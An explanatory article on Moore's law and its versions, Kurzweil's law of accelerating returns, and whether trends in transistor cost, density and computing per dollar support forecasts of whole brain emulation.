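# Moore's law, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and forecasts of brain emulation

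## What do the two laws claim, and what is brain emulation?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. The law of accelerating returns is a much wider claim by the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil that technology in general improves exponentially and that the pace of improvement itself keeps rising. Whole brain emulation, which does not yet exist, would be a computer model of one particular brain, close enough to the original in its inner workings to behave as that brain would. Forecasters have used both laws to estimate when such a model will become possible.

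### Moore's forecast of 1965

In 1965 Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor. The integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon that carries many components and the wiring between them, was then new and expensive, and its buyers were mostly military. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that as more components are put on a chip, the cost per component falls to a minimum and then rises. Adding components spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, but it also makes a circuit more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, and eventually the loss from defective circuits outweighs the saving.

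In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest in circuits with about 50 components. That number was roughly doubling each year as manufacturing improved, and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975. His forecast was for the circuit with the lowest cost per component, not the largest circuit anyone could build.

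"Components" also meant more than transistors, the electronic switches that people count today. Moore included resistors and diodes, as Tom Halfhill pointed out in Microprocessor Report (2004). Halfhill also complained that the sums do not work, since 50 doubled ten times gives 51,200. Moore's graph probably began with a single transistor in 1959, and sixteen doublings of one give 65,536. The figure of 1,000 for 1970 is too low by either calculation. Moore had little evidence in any case, since he drew his line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He said in an interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), that he had hardly cared about precision because he only wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap.

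### Doubling times, decade times and logarithmic plots

Moore drew his graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications. Each step on his axis was a doubling. A quantity that grows exponentially, by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, makes a straight line on such a plot. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years

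N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T), and so log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T.

The second expression describes a straight line with slope 1/T. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, T.

Forecasters often find it easier to use the decade time, which is the time a quantity takes to grow tenfold ("decade" here means a factor of ten, not ten years). Ten is about 2 to the power 3.32, so a decade time equals about 3.32 doubling times, and a quantity that doubles every two years has a decade time of about 6.6 years. Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, recalled that for a period in the 1970s the number of transistors shipped each year grew tenfold about every three years. Dividing three years by 3.32 gives a doubling time of about eleven months.

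| Doubling time | Growth per year | Decade time | Growth over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 3.3 years | about 1 billion-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | 5.0 years | about 1 million-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 6.6 years | about 33,000-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | 10.0 years | about 1,000-fold |

A logarithmic plot also makes past downturns look milder than they were. In the same keynote, Moore showed the chip industry's revenue on a logarithmic scale, where the 1985 slump appears as a small dent. He told the audience that Intel had lost a third of its workforce because of that slump.

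### The revision of 1975

By 1975 the largest circuits had stayed close to the trend Moore had predicted. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had raised the density of components about 32 times. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", chiefly squeezing wasted space out of the layout. The total growth amounts to about sixteen doublings, of which larger chips supplied a little over four, finer lines five, and cleverness between six and seven.

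Cleverness had contributed the most to growth, and it was about to run out. A new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, packed its elements so tightly that Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, the sixteen years would have seen about nine doublings, or one every 1.7 years. Moore estimated that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Unlike the earlier one-year figure, this estimate had an engineering argument behind it. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) explained that he had rounded the share of cleverness up to half of all progress "for simplicity's sake". He also admitted to a mistake in timing. Charge-coupled memories failed commercially because stray radiation from their packaging wiped out stored bits, so growth slowed at once instead of after five years.

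### The versions in circulation

Moore credited Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, with naming the law. By the time the name caught on, it covered several different trends. Mollick (2006) traced the history and concluded that Moore's law is a number of laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. Moore observed that people came to apply the name to almost anything that makes a straight line on logarithmic paper.

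The most common version of Moore's law counts transistors. Intel's *Press Kit* says the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles every two years "with minimal rise in cost". This version mentions cost, as the original did, but leaves out the minimum-cost circuit. Density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is a separate quantity, since a chip can also gain transistors by getting bigger. Mollick measured density on 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months.

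Speed is further removed, since it can rise while the transistor count stays the same. Mollick's example is Intel's 486 processor, which went from 20 million instructions per second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991 with no change in its transistor count. Moore regarded cost as central, and in his 1997 keynote he said the average price of a transistor had fallen almost a millionfold over some thirty years. Progress on any one of these measures can speed up or stall while the others continue as before.

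The figure of 18 months, perhaps the most quoted, is not Moore's. "I never said 18 months," he told Scientific American in September 1997. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* traces it to David House, an Intel executive, around 1975. In the usual account, House was talking about computer performance, which improves with faster transistors as well as more of them. Halfhill's explanation was that people split the difference between Moore's 12 months and his 24. The two accounts are compatible, since people could easily have kept House's figure for performance as a compromise between Moore's two figures for transistor counts.

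The doubling interval makes a large difference over several decades. Halfhill started from 50 transistors on an economical chip in 1965 and calculated the number in 2004 for three intervals. Doubling every 24 months gives 37 million transistors, doubling every 18 months gives 3.3 billion, and doubling every 12 months, as Moore originally proposed, gives 27.4 trillion.

### The law of accelerating returns

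In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology, like living things, as a product of evolution. He argues that an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to build the next, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. When one technical approach, which he calls a "paradigm", reaches its limits, another replaces it and growth continues.

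This second kind of growth is double exponential, so it curves upward on a logarithmic plot, where ordinary exponential growth is a straight line. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one paradigm among several in the history of computing. He prefers to measure computing speed per unit of cost, or price-performance, because it also captures improvements in computer design that a transistor count misses. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) extends the claim to a wide range of technologies beyond computers. Moore extrapolated one industry's product for ten years and guessed at the end date, whereas Kurzweil's claim has no end date and covers everything from the first cells onward.

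### Whole brain emulation

The usual definition of brain emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a May 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Brain emulation means scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. This requires equipment to scan the tissue, methods to turn the images into a working model, and a computer powerful enough to run the model.

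Emulation is a stricter word than simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does on the outside, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of cause and effect that produces it. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Let a system have a state x, which changes under a rule f in response to inputs I, and let it produce outputs O through a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

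A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs lead to the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A printed table of a pocket calculator's answers would simulate the calculator, whereas a program that took the calculator's registers through the same steps would emulate it. The program could still ignore the electrons in the circuits. Modelling a brain also requires choosing a level of detail, the finest biological feature that the model represents, and nobody knows yet which level is fine enough.

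The formal definition, taken strictly, is too demanding for brain emulation. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny differences in their starting state grow until the outcomes are unrelated. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard that requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The emulation would then behave in a way the original brain could have, though perhaps not exactly as it did.

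Forecasts of "brain emulation" can also refer to different levels of success. On the roadmap's scale, a modest success would produce recognisable brain activity, such as sleep or wakefulness. A greater success would produce the full range of human behaviour and the capacity to learn. An individual emulation, the level required to emulate "a particular brain", would also retain most of the memories and skills of the person scanned.

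An emulation is tested by how faithfully it reproduces the original brain, including flaws such as a poor memory for names. This distinguishes it from a machine that matches human ability, which engineers can test by what it does and whose internal workings may not resemble anything in biology. A program might do every human job without emulating anyone's brain, while an emulated mouse would be a major achievement for the field even though it could not do human work.

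Emulating a brain also requires a different method from designing a human-level machine. The machine's designers must find some way to produce its abilities. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that the builders of an emulation could copy the brain's parts and the local rules by which they interact, without understanding how these produce thought, though they concede that the builders would need some understanding of function to know which data matter. They also count artificial intelligence among the technologies that might overtake emulation, so a date for human-level machines cannot also serve as a date for emulated brains.

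### Where the two subjects meet

If a brain's activity is computable, a general-purpose computer with enough memory and time could in principle reproduce it, but that computer might cost more than anyone could afford. Estimates of the processing required usually use FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. The same chip can often perform far more of these operations per second at low numerical precision than at high precision, so FLOPS figures need care to compare.

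With such an estimate, the growth of computing can be used to forecast when emulation could become possible. Sandberg and Bostrom describe how to estimate the storage and processing an emulation would need at each level of detail, compare these needs with scenarios for future hardware and scanning, and find the earliest date at which an emulation would be possible at a given price. Suppose the best computer within some budget is a thousand times too slow. Closing the gap takes about ten doublings of the speed a dollar buys. That would take about 10 years if the speed doubles every year, 20 if it doubles every two years, and 30 if it doubles every three.

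This calculation requires a trend in price-performance, but Moore forecast the number of components on the cheapest kind of circuit. A forecaster who uses his law here must assume that speed per dollar rises in step with that number. Even then, the result is only the earliest date at which the hardware would suffice. Emulation also requires the scan and the model to be ready, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves warn that Moore's law becomes less likely to hold the further ahead one looks.

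## Which versions of Moore's law have held, and which have stopped?

Transistor counts are still growing, though more slowly than Moore's two-year doubling. Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, and the price of a transistor, which mattered most to Moore, seems to be rising with the newest chips. Computing speed per dollar, which emulation forecasts depend on, has almost stopped improving for ordinary processors but still doubles about every two years for AI chips.

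### Transistor counts and density

Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, collected the specifications of chips that researchers used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the number of transistors on these chips doubled every 2.9 years, with a margin of error from 2.5 to 3.3. At that rate, the number grows 22-fold in thirteen years, compared with 90-fold if it doubles every two years.

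In 1975 Moore listed larger chips as one of three sources of growth in the number of components per chip. That source has nearly run out, because the machines that print the most advanced chips can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, and the biggest chips have reached that size. Designers can still join several pieces of silicon in one package, but each piece adds to the cost. Otherwise, adding more transistors requires higher density.

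Density has slowed much more than the transistor count. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, calls its recent manufacturing processes N5, N3 and N2, after 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, although nothing on the chips is actually that size. TSMC puts the chip density of N2, which entered production in late 2025, at more than 1.15 times that of its 3-nanometre process. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*, this figure is for a mixed chip of 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analogue circuits. By the same measure, N3E, the cheaper version of N3, is about 1.3 times as dense as N5. Together, the two gains make N2 about 1.5 times as dense as N5, which appeared five years or so earlier. At that rate density doubles about every nine years, compared with every 26 months for Mollick's memory chips.

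The average combines logic and memory, which have shrunk at different rates. SRAM, the fast memory built into processors for the data they need most urgently, has almost stopped shrinking. James reports in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* that SRAM cells are no smaller in N3E than in N5. Lammers, writing for Semiconductor Digest, quotes a TSMC vice president's figures of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre for N2 and 32 for N5, a gain of 19% in about five years.

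Reports disagree about whether the memory cell shrank in N2. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives its area as about 0.0175 square micrometres, down from 0.021. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, gives 0.021 for N2 as well, and attributes the gain in density to trimming the control circuits around the cells. Both accounts are arithmetically possible. A square millimetre packed with cells of 0.021 square micrometres would hold about 48 million bits. N5 achieved two thirds of that, and N2 could achieve four fifths with the same cell if the surrounding circuits took less room. Assuming that those circuits still take up a third of the area gives the smaller cell size, so that figure may have been inferred from the density. Lapedus drew on TSMC's later and more detailed presentation, so his account is more likely. If he is right, the gain came from what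 Moore called cleverness, and further trimming can recover at most the fifth of the area that the surrounding circuits still occupy.

### Dennard scaling and clock speed

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip full of them ran no hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its operating voltage by the same factor, it switches faster and uses less power, so a chip of the same size can hold more transistors without producing more heat.

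1. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the chip.
2. Its capacitance, the charge it must store for each volt, falls to 1/k. Since the voltage has fallen too, the charge needed to switch it falls to 1/k².
3. The current that delivers this charge falls only to 1/k. Switching therefore takes 1/k of the time, and the chip's clock, which sets the pace of its operations, can run k times as fast.
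4. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency. This changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k².
5. With k² times as many transistors, each using 1/k² of the power, the chip gives off as much heat per square millimetre as before.

From one generation to the next, k was typically 1.4, so a chip of the same area had twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, and used the same power.

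Engineers could not lower the supply voltage much below one volt because transistors leak current. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, and engineers have to lower that threshold along with the supply voltage, or the transistor switches too slowly. But even a transistor that is off leaks a little current, and lowering the threshold by about a tenth of a volt increases the leakage roughly tenfold. Leakage was negligible when supplies ran at five volts, but near one volt it became a large part of a chip's power consumption.

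With the voltage stuck, step 4 becomes (1/k) × 1 × k = 1. Each transistor now uses as much power as its larger predecessor did, so a chip with twice as many transistors in the same area and a 40% faster clock would produce twice as much heat per square millimetre. Even at an unchanged clock speed, the heat would rise by a factor of k. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, place the end of Dennard scaling around 2004 and say that clock speeds stalled soon after.

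Clock speeds stopped rising abruptly after decades of rapid growth. Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) gives the median clock speed of the computers in its sample as 8 million cycles per second in the 1980s, 182 million in the 1990s and 1.8 billion between 2000 and 2006. Epoch AI found no significant change in clock speed among machine-learning chips from 2010 to 2023, the fastest of which ran at about 2.2 billion cycles per second. Most of these chips are graphics processors (GPUs), which trade clock speed for many simple units working in parallel. Their absolute speeds are therefore not strictly comparable with those of ordinary processors, but the trend is clearly flat.

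Designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. This helps only with work that can be split up. Coyle and Hampton measured performance with the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of tests based on real programs. They found that the time to finish a single task began to improve more slowly around 2005, but the number of tasks a machine could complete in a given time kept growing at its old pace until about 2015.

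### Energy efficiency

Dennard scaling also explains much of Koomey's law. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey observed that computations per unit of energy had doubled about every year and a half since the 1940s. The energy to switch a transistor is proportional to capacitance × voltage², so under Dennard's rules it falls by a factor of k³, or about 2.8, each generation. At two years a generation, efficiency doubles every 1.3 years. If the voltage is fixed, energy per switch falls only by a factor of k, and efficiency takes four years to double.

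Recent measurements fall between these two rates. Epoch AI found that efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 3.0 years in machine-learning chips and every 2.7 years in GPUs generally. It based this on the power each chip's cooling system must be able to remove, which is only a rough guide to consumption. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports a faster rate for the leading AI chips, a doubling every two years. TSMC claims a more than 140-fold gain in energy-efficient computing between its 28-nanometre process and N2, according to the trade site SemiWiki. Those processes are about fourteen years apart, so the manufacturer's figure also implies a doubling about every two years.

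Koomey's law has slowed but not stopped. Better circuit design and more specialised chips have made up for some of the efficiency gains lost when chip voltages stopped falling.

### Memory

A processor can only work as fast as data reaches it. On the machine-learning chips Epoch AI studied, 32-bit computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, but memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to or from its main memory each second, doubled only every 4.1 years. Memory capacity doubled about every four years. At those rates, a chip becomes 37 times as fast at arithmetic over twelve years but less than eight times as fast at moving data. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

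Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, shows how wide the gap between arithmetic and memory speed has become. It can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only about 3.3 trillion bytes per second from memory, so a program must perform about 300 operations for every byte it fetches to keep the arithmetic units busy. Many programs cannot, which is one reason real performance falls short of the specification. Epoch AI cites estimates that common supercomputing work achieves 5% to 20% of a machine's peak speed and that training AI models achieves 20% to 70%.

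Links between chips vary even more. The ordinary connection between a processor and its accelerator chips sped up from 32 to 128 billion bytes per second between 2011 and 2023, doubling every six years. Nvidia's own link between H100s carries 900 billion bytes per second. A large model spread over thousands of chips depends on such links, but the price of a single chip does not include the network.

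The price of memory depends on supply and demand as well as on technology, and by 2026 AI companies were buying all that manufacturers could make of some kinds of memory. Bajarin (2026) wrote in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* in April that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside AI processors, was "essentially spoken for into 2028". A shortage like this raises prices even if the cost of making memory stays the same. It is cyclical in that prices should ease once new factories open.

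Bajarin also describes a cost of stacking memory that new factories would not remove. Each added layer raises the chance of failure, because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer had a 98% chance of surviving assembly, a stack of twelve would survive only 78% of the time. So stacked memory may stay expensive after the shortage ends, while ordinary memory gets cheaper again. A few years of high prices are not enough to tell whether the long decline in memory prices has ended.

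### The cost of a transistor

TSMC sells its customers whole wafers, which are 300-millimetre silicon discs that each hold many copies of a chip. It does not publish its prices, so the available figures are press estimates. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* cites Taiwanese press estimates of about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre (N2) wafer and $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3-nanometre one. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites the same $30,000 from another Taiwanese newspaper and puts the increase at about 66%.

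The wafers are all the same size. If the share of working chips is the same too, the change in price per transistor is the change in wafer price divided by the change in density. N2 wafers cost 1.5 to 1.67 times as much as 3-nanometre wafers and hold 1.15 times as many transistors, so

1.5 / 1.15 = 1.30 and 1.67 / 1.15 = 1.45.

By these estimates, a transistor costs 30% to 45% more on N2 than on the previous process. TSMC would have had to raise density by at least 50% to keep the cost per transistor from rising.

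The same calculation can start from N5, for which HWCooling gives an estimate of $16,000 a wafer in 2020.

| Process | Estimated wafer price | Density (N5 = 1) | Price per transistor (N5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | $16,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 nm | $18,000–20,000 | 1.3 | 0.87–0.96 |
| N2 | $30,000 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The price per transistor fell slightly from N5 to the 3-nanometre process and then rose. Inflation of 4% a year for five years would raise prices by 22%, which would account for nearly all of the increase between N5 and N2. In real terms, a transistor cost about the same in 2025 as in 2020. Five years without a real fall in price is already a break from the steep decline that Moore described.

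Analysts disagree about when the cost per transistor stopped falling. Sims mentions an analysis in which it has not fallen for more than a decade. Bajarin puts the turning point at N2 and its successor A16, though he agrees that earlier gains had become marginal. His own model estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost $5.40 to make on N5 and roughly $11 on A16, with a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens. He is more confident that the cost rises than about how much. The model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it. But it estimates manufacturing cost, whereas wafer prices include TSMC's profit and could rise simply because its customers have few alternatives. Bajarin also points to physical reasons for manufacturing cost to rise. A factory producing 50,000 wafers a month needed about $16 billion of investment for N5 and needs $28 to $30 billion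 for N2 or A16.

G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, reached a similar view after decades of defending Moore's law. His *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) argues that the cost per unit of wafer area now rises faster than density. His *Moore's Law broken?* reports that Moore himself said in the 1990s that the law would fail if the cost per area rose by more than 30%. The increase to N2's reported price is well past that limit, but so were earlier increases. HWCooling's estimates go from $6,000 at 10 nanometres to $10,000 at 7 and $16,000 at 5, jumps of about 60% each. Moore's limit made sense when density doubled with every generation, because a 30% rise in the cost of area would still have cut the cost of a transistor by a third.

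The estimates agree most closely on recent years. The decline in cost per transistor had become slow by about 2020, and TSMC's N2 process did not speed it up again. Working out exactly when the decline ended would require prices that TSMC keeps secret.

### Computing speed per dollar since 1850

Computing need not get more expensive when transistors do, because designers can get more work out of each transistor. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, measured the price of computing itself, using data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He expressed their speed as a multiple of that of a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in eighty. His prices include the cost of owning and running the machine, adjusted for inflation.

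Nordhaus had to link several tests, from addition times to modern benchmarks, because machines a century apart do such different work. Errors could have built up across these links, so he checked the index by having a modern computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the linked index, which is close for a comparison on this scale. The data before 1945 are much weaker. Estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three, and Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only twelve of the early technologies.

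From 1850 to 2006, computing per dollar improved by a factor of about seven trillion. Almost all of that improvement came after a break in the trend that Nordhaus dates to about 1944. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version, estimated that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

Coyle and Hampton, of Cambridge University, measured the cost of computing since 2000, using benchmark scores and release prices for processors and Epoch AI's data for GPUs. Their rates can't be compared directly with Nordhaus's. Both studies write their rates as percentages, but Nordhaus uses natural logarithms and Coyle and Hampton use base 10. A decline of "19.5%" a year in Coyle and Hampton's tables means that the cost fell by 0.195 powers of ten, or 36%, each year. The table below converts all the rates to ordinary growth rates and adds Epoch AI's latest figure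 for AI chips.

| Study and hardware | Period | Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, all devices | 1850–1945 | under 1% a year | no clear trend |
| | 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| | 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| | 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| | 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| | 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| | 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, ordinary processors | 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 years |
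| | 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton, GPUs | 2006–2015 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI, AI chips | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The growth rate has never been steady for long. Nordhaus could not explain the slow years around 1980. Progress was fastest between 1985 and 2006, when clock speeds were rising about tenfold a decade or more. Extending a trend fitted to that period assumes continued growth from rising clock speeds, which were about to stop contributing.

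Nordhaus found that between 1982 and 2001, computer power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law would predict. He used the 18-month doubling that Moore disowned, so the difference would be larger against the two-year version. After 2000, growth fell below the rate Moore's law would predict. Coyle and Hampton found that processor performance improved more slowly than a two-year doubling in every period they examined.

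The 21-year doubling time for recent processors overstates the slowdown. It is an average over four benchmarks, and the cost of computing rose on one of them, which tests how fast a machine finishes a single task in floating-point arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have raised the price of machines that do this well. Without that benchmark, the doubling time is about eight years, which is still far slower than before 2005.

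The overall rate of improvement in computing also depends on how much of the work has moved to GPUs, and nobody records that share. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs under different assumptions about the share of GPUs, and their estimates of the doubling time for 2015 to 2022 ranged from 3.6 to 16 years.

### AI chips and numerical precision

GPUs have kept improving because they perform many simple operations in parallel and depend less on clock speed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts their peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic per dollar of purchase price, excluding electricity and cooling. In Ponce's chart of similar data, the best card on the market went from about 500 million operations per second per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022, a doubling every 2.1 years. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.5 years for GPUs of all kinds and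 2.1 years for machine-learning chips, though the second estimate uses only 33 chips and the true value could lie between 1.6 and 2.9 years.

These series hold the precision of the arithmetic fixed, but chip makers have put much of their effort into arithmetic with fewer digits, because AI models tolerate rounding errors well. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory. Epoch AI found that chips were on average about 8 times faster with 16-bit numbers, and 13 times faster with 8-bit whole numbers, than the same chips were with 32-bit numbers. At the usual pace of one doubling every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain would have taken about seven years.

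Using fewer digits accounts for only part of this. Compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 is about 7 times as fast in a shortened 19-bit format, 15 times in 16-bit and 30 times in 8-bit. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed, as one would expect from halving the length of the numbers. But most of the initial sevenfold jump comes from tensor cores, circuits that only multiply matrices (tables of numbers). A program that cannot use matrix multiplication gets little benefit from them, however few digits it needs.

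Mixing number formats in one chart can make the trend look much steeper. Suppose a ten-year chart begins with 32-bit speeds and ends with 16-bit ones. Progress at a fixed precision contributes 4.3 doublings, and the change of format contributes another three. The chart then shows a doubling every 1.4 years, although performance at a fixed precision doubled every 2.3 years. "Huang's law", the claim that GPU performance doubles about every 1.1 years, is much faster than the fixed-precision rate, and changes of format probably explain much of the difference. Rahman (2024) measured 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic separately in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* and found that they improved at nearly the same rate.

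This gain also has a limit, because halving the length of a 32-bit number five times leaves a single bit. Some chips already work with 4-bit numbers.

Epoch AI's newest estimate, in the last row of the table, adjusts for precision by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit raises the measure only if the speed more than doubles. Gains from tensor cores still count in full. On this measure, the computing power that buyers of AI chips got per dollar grew by 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the same rate.

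Three years is a short period, and growth within it was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. A longer comparison gives some support to the overall rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

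The estimate also depends on whose price it uses. Epoch AI uses the price customers pay for Nvidia's chips, but for Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what those companies pay their manufacturers. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e has almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, while Nvidia's GB300 has 2.3 times. Some of this difference is Nvidia's profit margin, and a fall in that margin could make computing cheaper for a while without any advance in technology.

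Spending has grown faster than performance per dollar. According to *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year. A forecast for an emulation on a fixed budget can use only the growth in performance per dollar.

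## What does Kurzweil add to Moore, and how good is his evidence?

Moore forecast the progress of integrated circuits. Kurzweil adds a reason why computing should keep improving after integrated circuits reach their limits, and why the improvement should speed up. His data match the late twentieth century well. Since about 2005, though, improvement has not sped up as he expected, and the equations he uses to explain the acceleration conflict with his own data.

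### The argument of the 2001 essay

Kurzweil starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use each generation of computers to help design the next, so better computers bring the next improvement sooner. For example, he writes in an essay collected in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020) that engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later designers had computers work out many of the details.

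Money provides a second feedback, because people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and some of that spending pays for further improvement. Kurzweil thinks this feedback makes the growth double exponential.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technique improves for ever. Each follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. As it levels off, investors fund possible replacements, one of which is usually already in use in a small market. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes through the 1950s, until by about 1960 they could not make them any smaller and still keep a vacuum inside. By then transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil argues that a chain of these curves, each starting as the last one flattens, adds up to continuing exponential growth.

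Kurzweil counts integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm of computing. The first four were electromechanical calculators, such as those used in the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum-tube computers and computers built from separate transistors. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat ones. He applied the same argument to DNA sequencing, data storage and communications, and extended it back to biological evolution.

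### The plot of 49 machines

Kurzweil's main evidence for acceleration in computing is a plot of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the results curved upward. He read off a doubling time of three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote.

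Kurzweil explained the yearly doubling of computing power by arguing that it quadrupled every two years, because chips held twice as many transistors, as Moore's law predicts, and ran twice as fast, since electrons had less far to travel. But under Dennard's rules each generation ran only about 40% faster, so computing power grew 2.8-fold every two years and doubled every 1.3 years. The gain in speed disappeared when clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s.

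Kurzweil also fitted a formula to the data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11.

This is a true double exponential, since the year appears in an exponent in the formula for a logarithm. The growth rate on this curve doubles every 57 years. The table compares the formula's doubling time at the middle of each period with the measured rates given earlier.

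| Period | Kurzweil's formula | Measured | Source of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 years | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 years | 3.2 years | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 years | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |
| 2006–2015 | 1.1 years | 2.1 years (GPUs) | Coyle and Hampton |
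| 2015–2022 | 1.0 years | 3.7 years (GPUs) | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2023–2025 | 0.9 years | 1.7 years (AI chips) | Epoch AI |

The doubling times in Kurzweil's formula get steadily shorter, but the measured ones rise and fall. He wrote in the middle of the fastest stretch on record, when a doubling time of about a year was accurate. Even with the recent recovery in AI chips, growth is about half the rate his formula gives.

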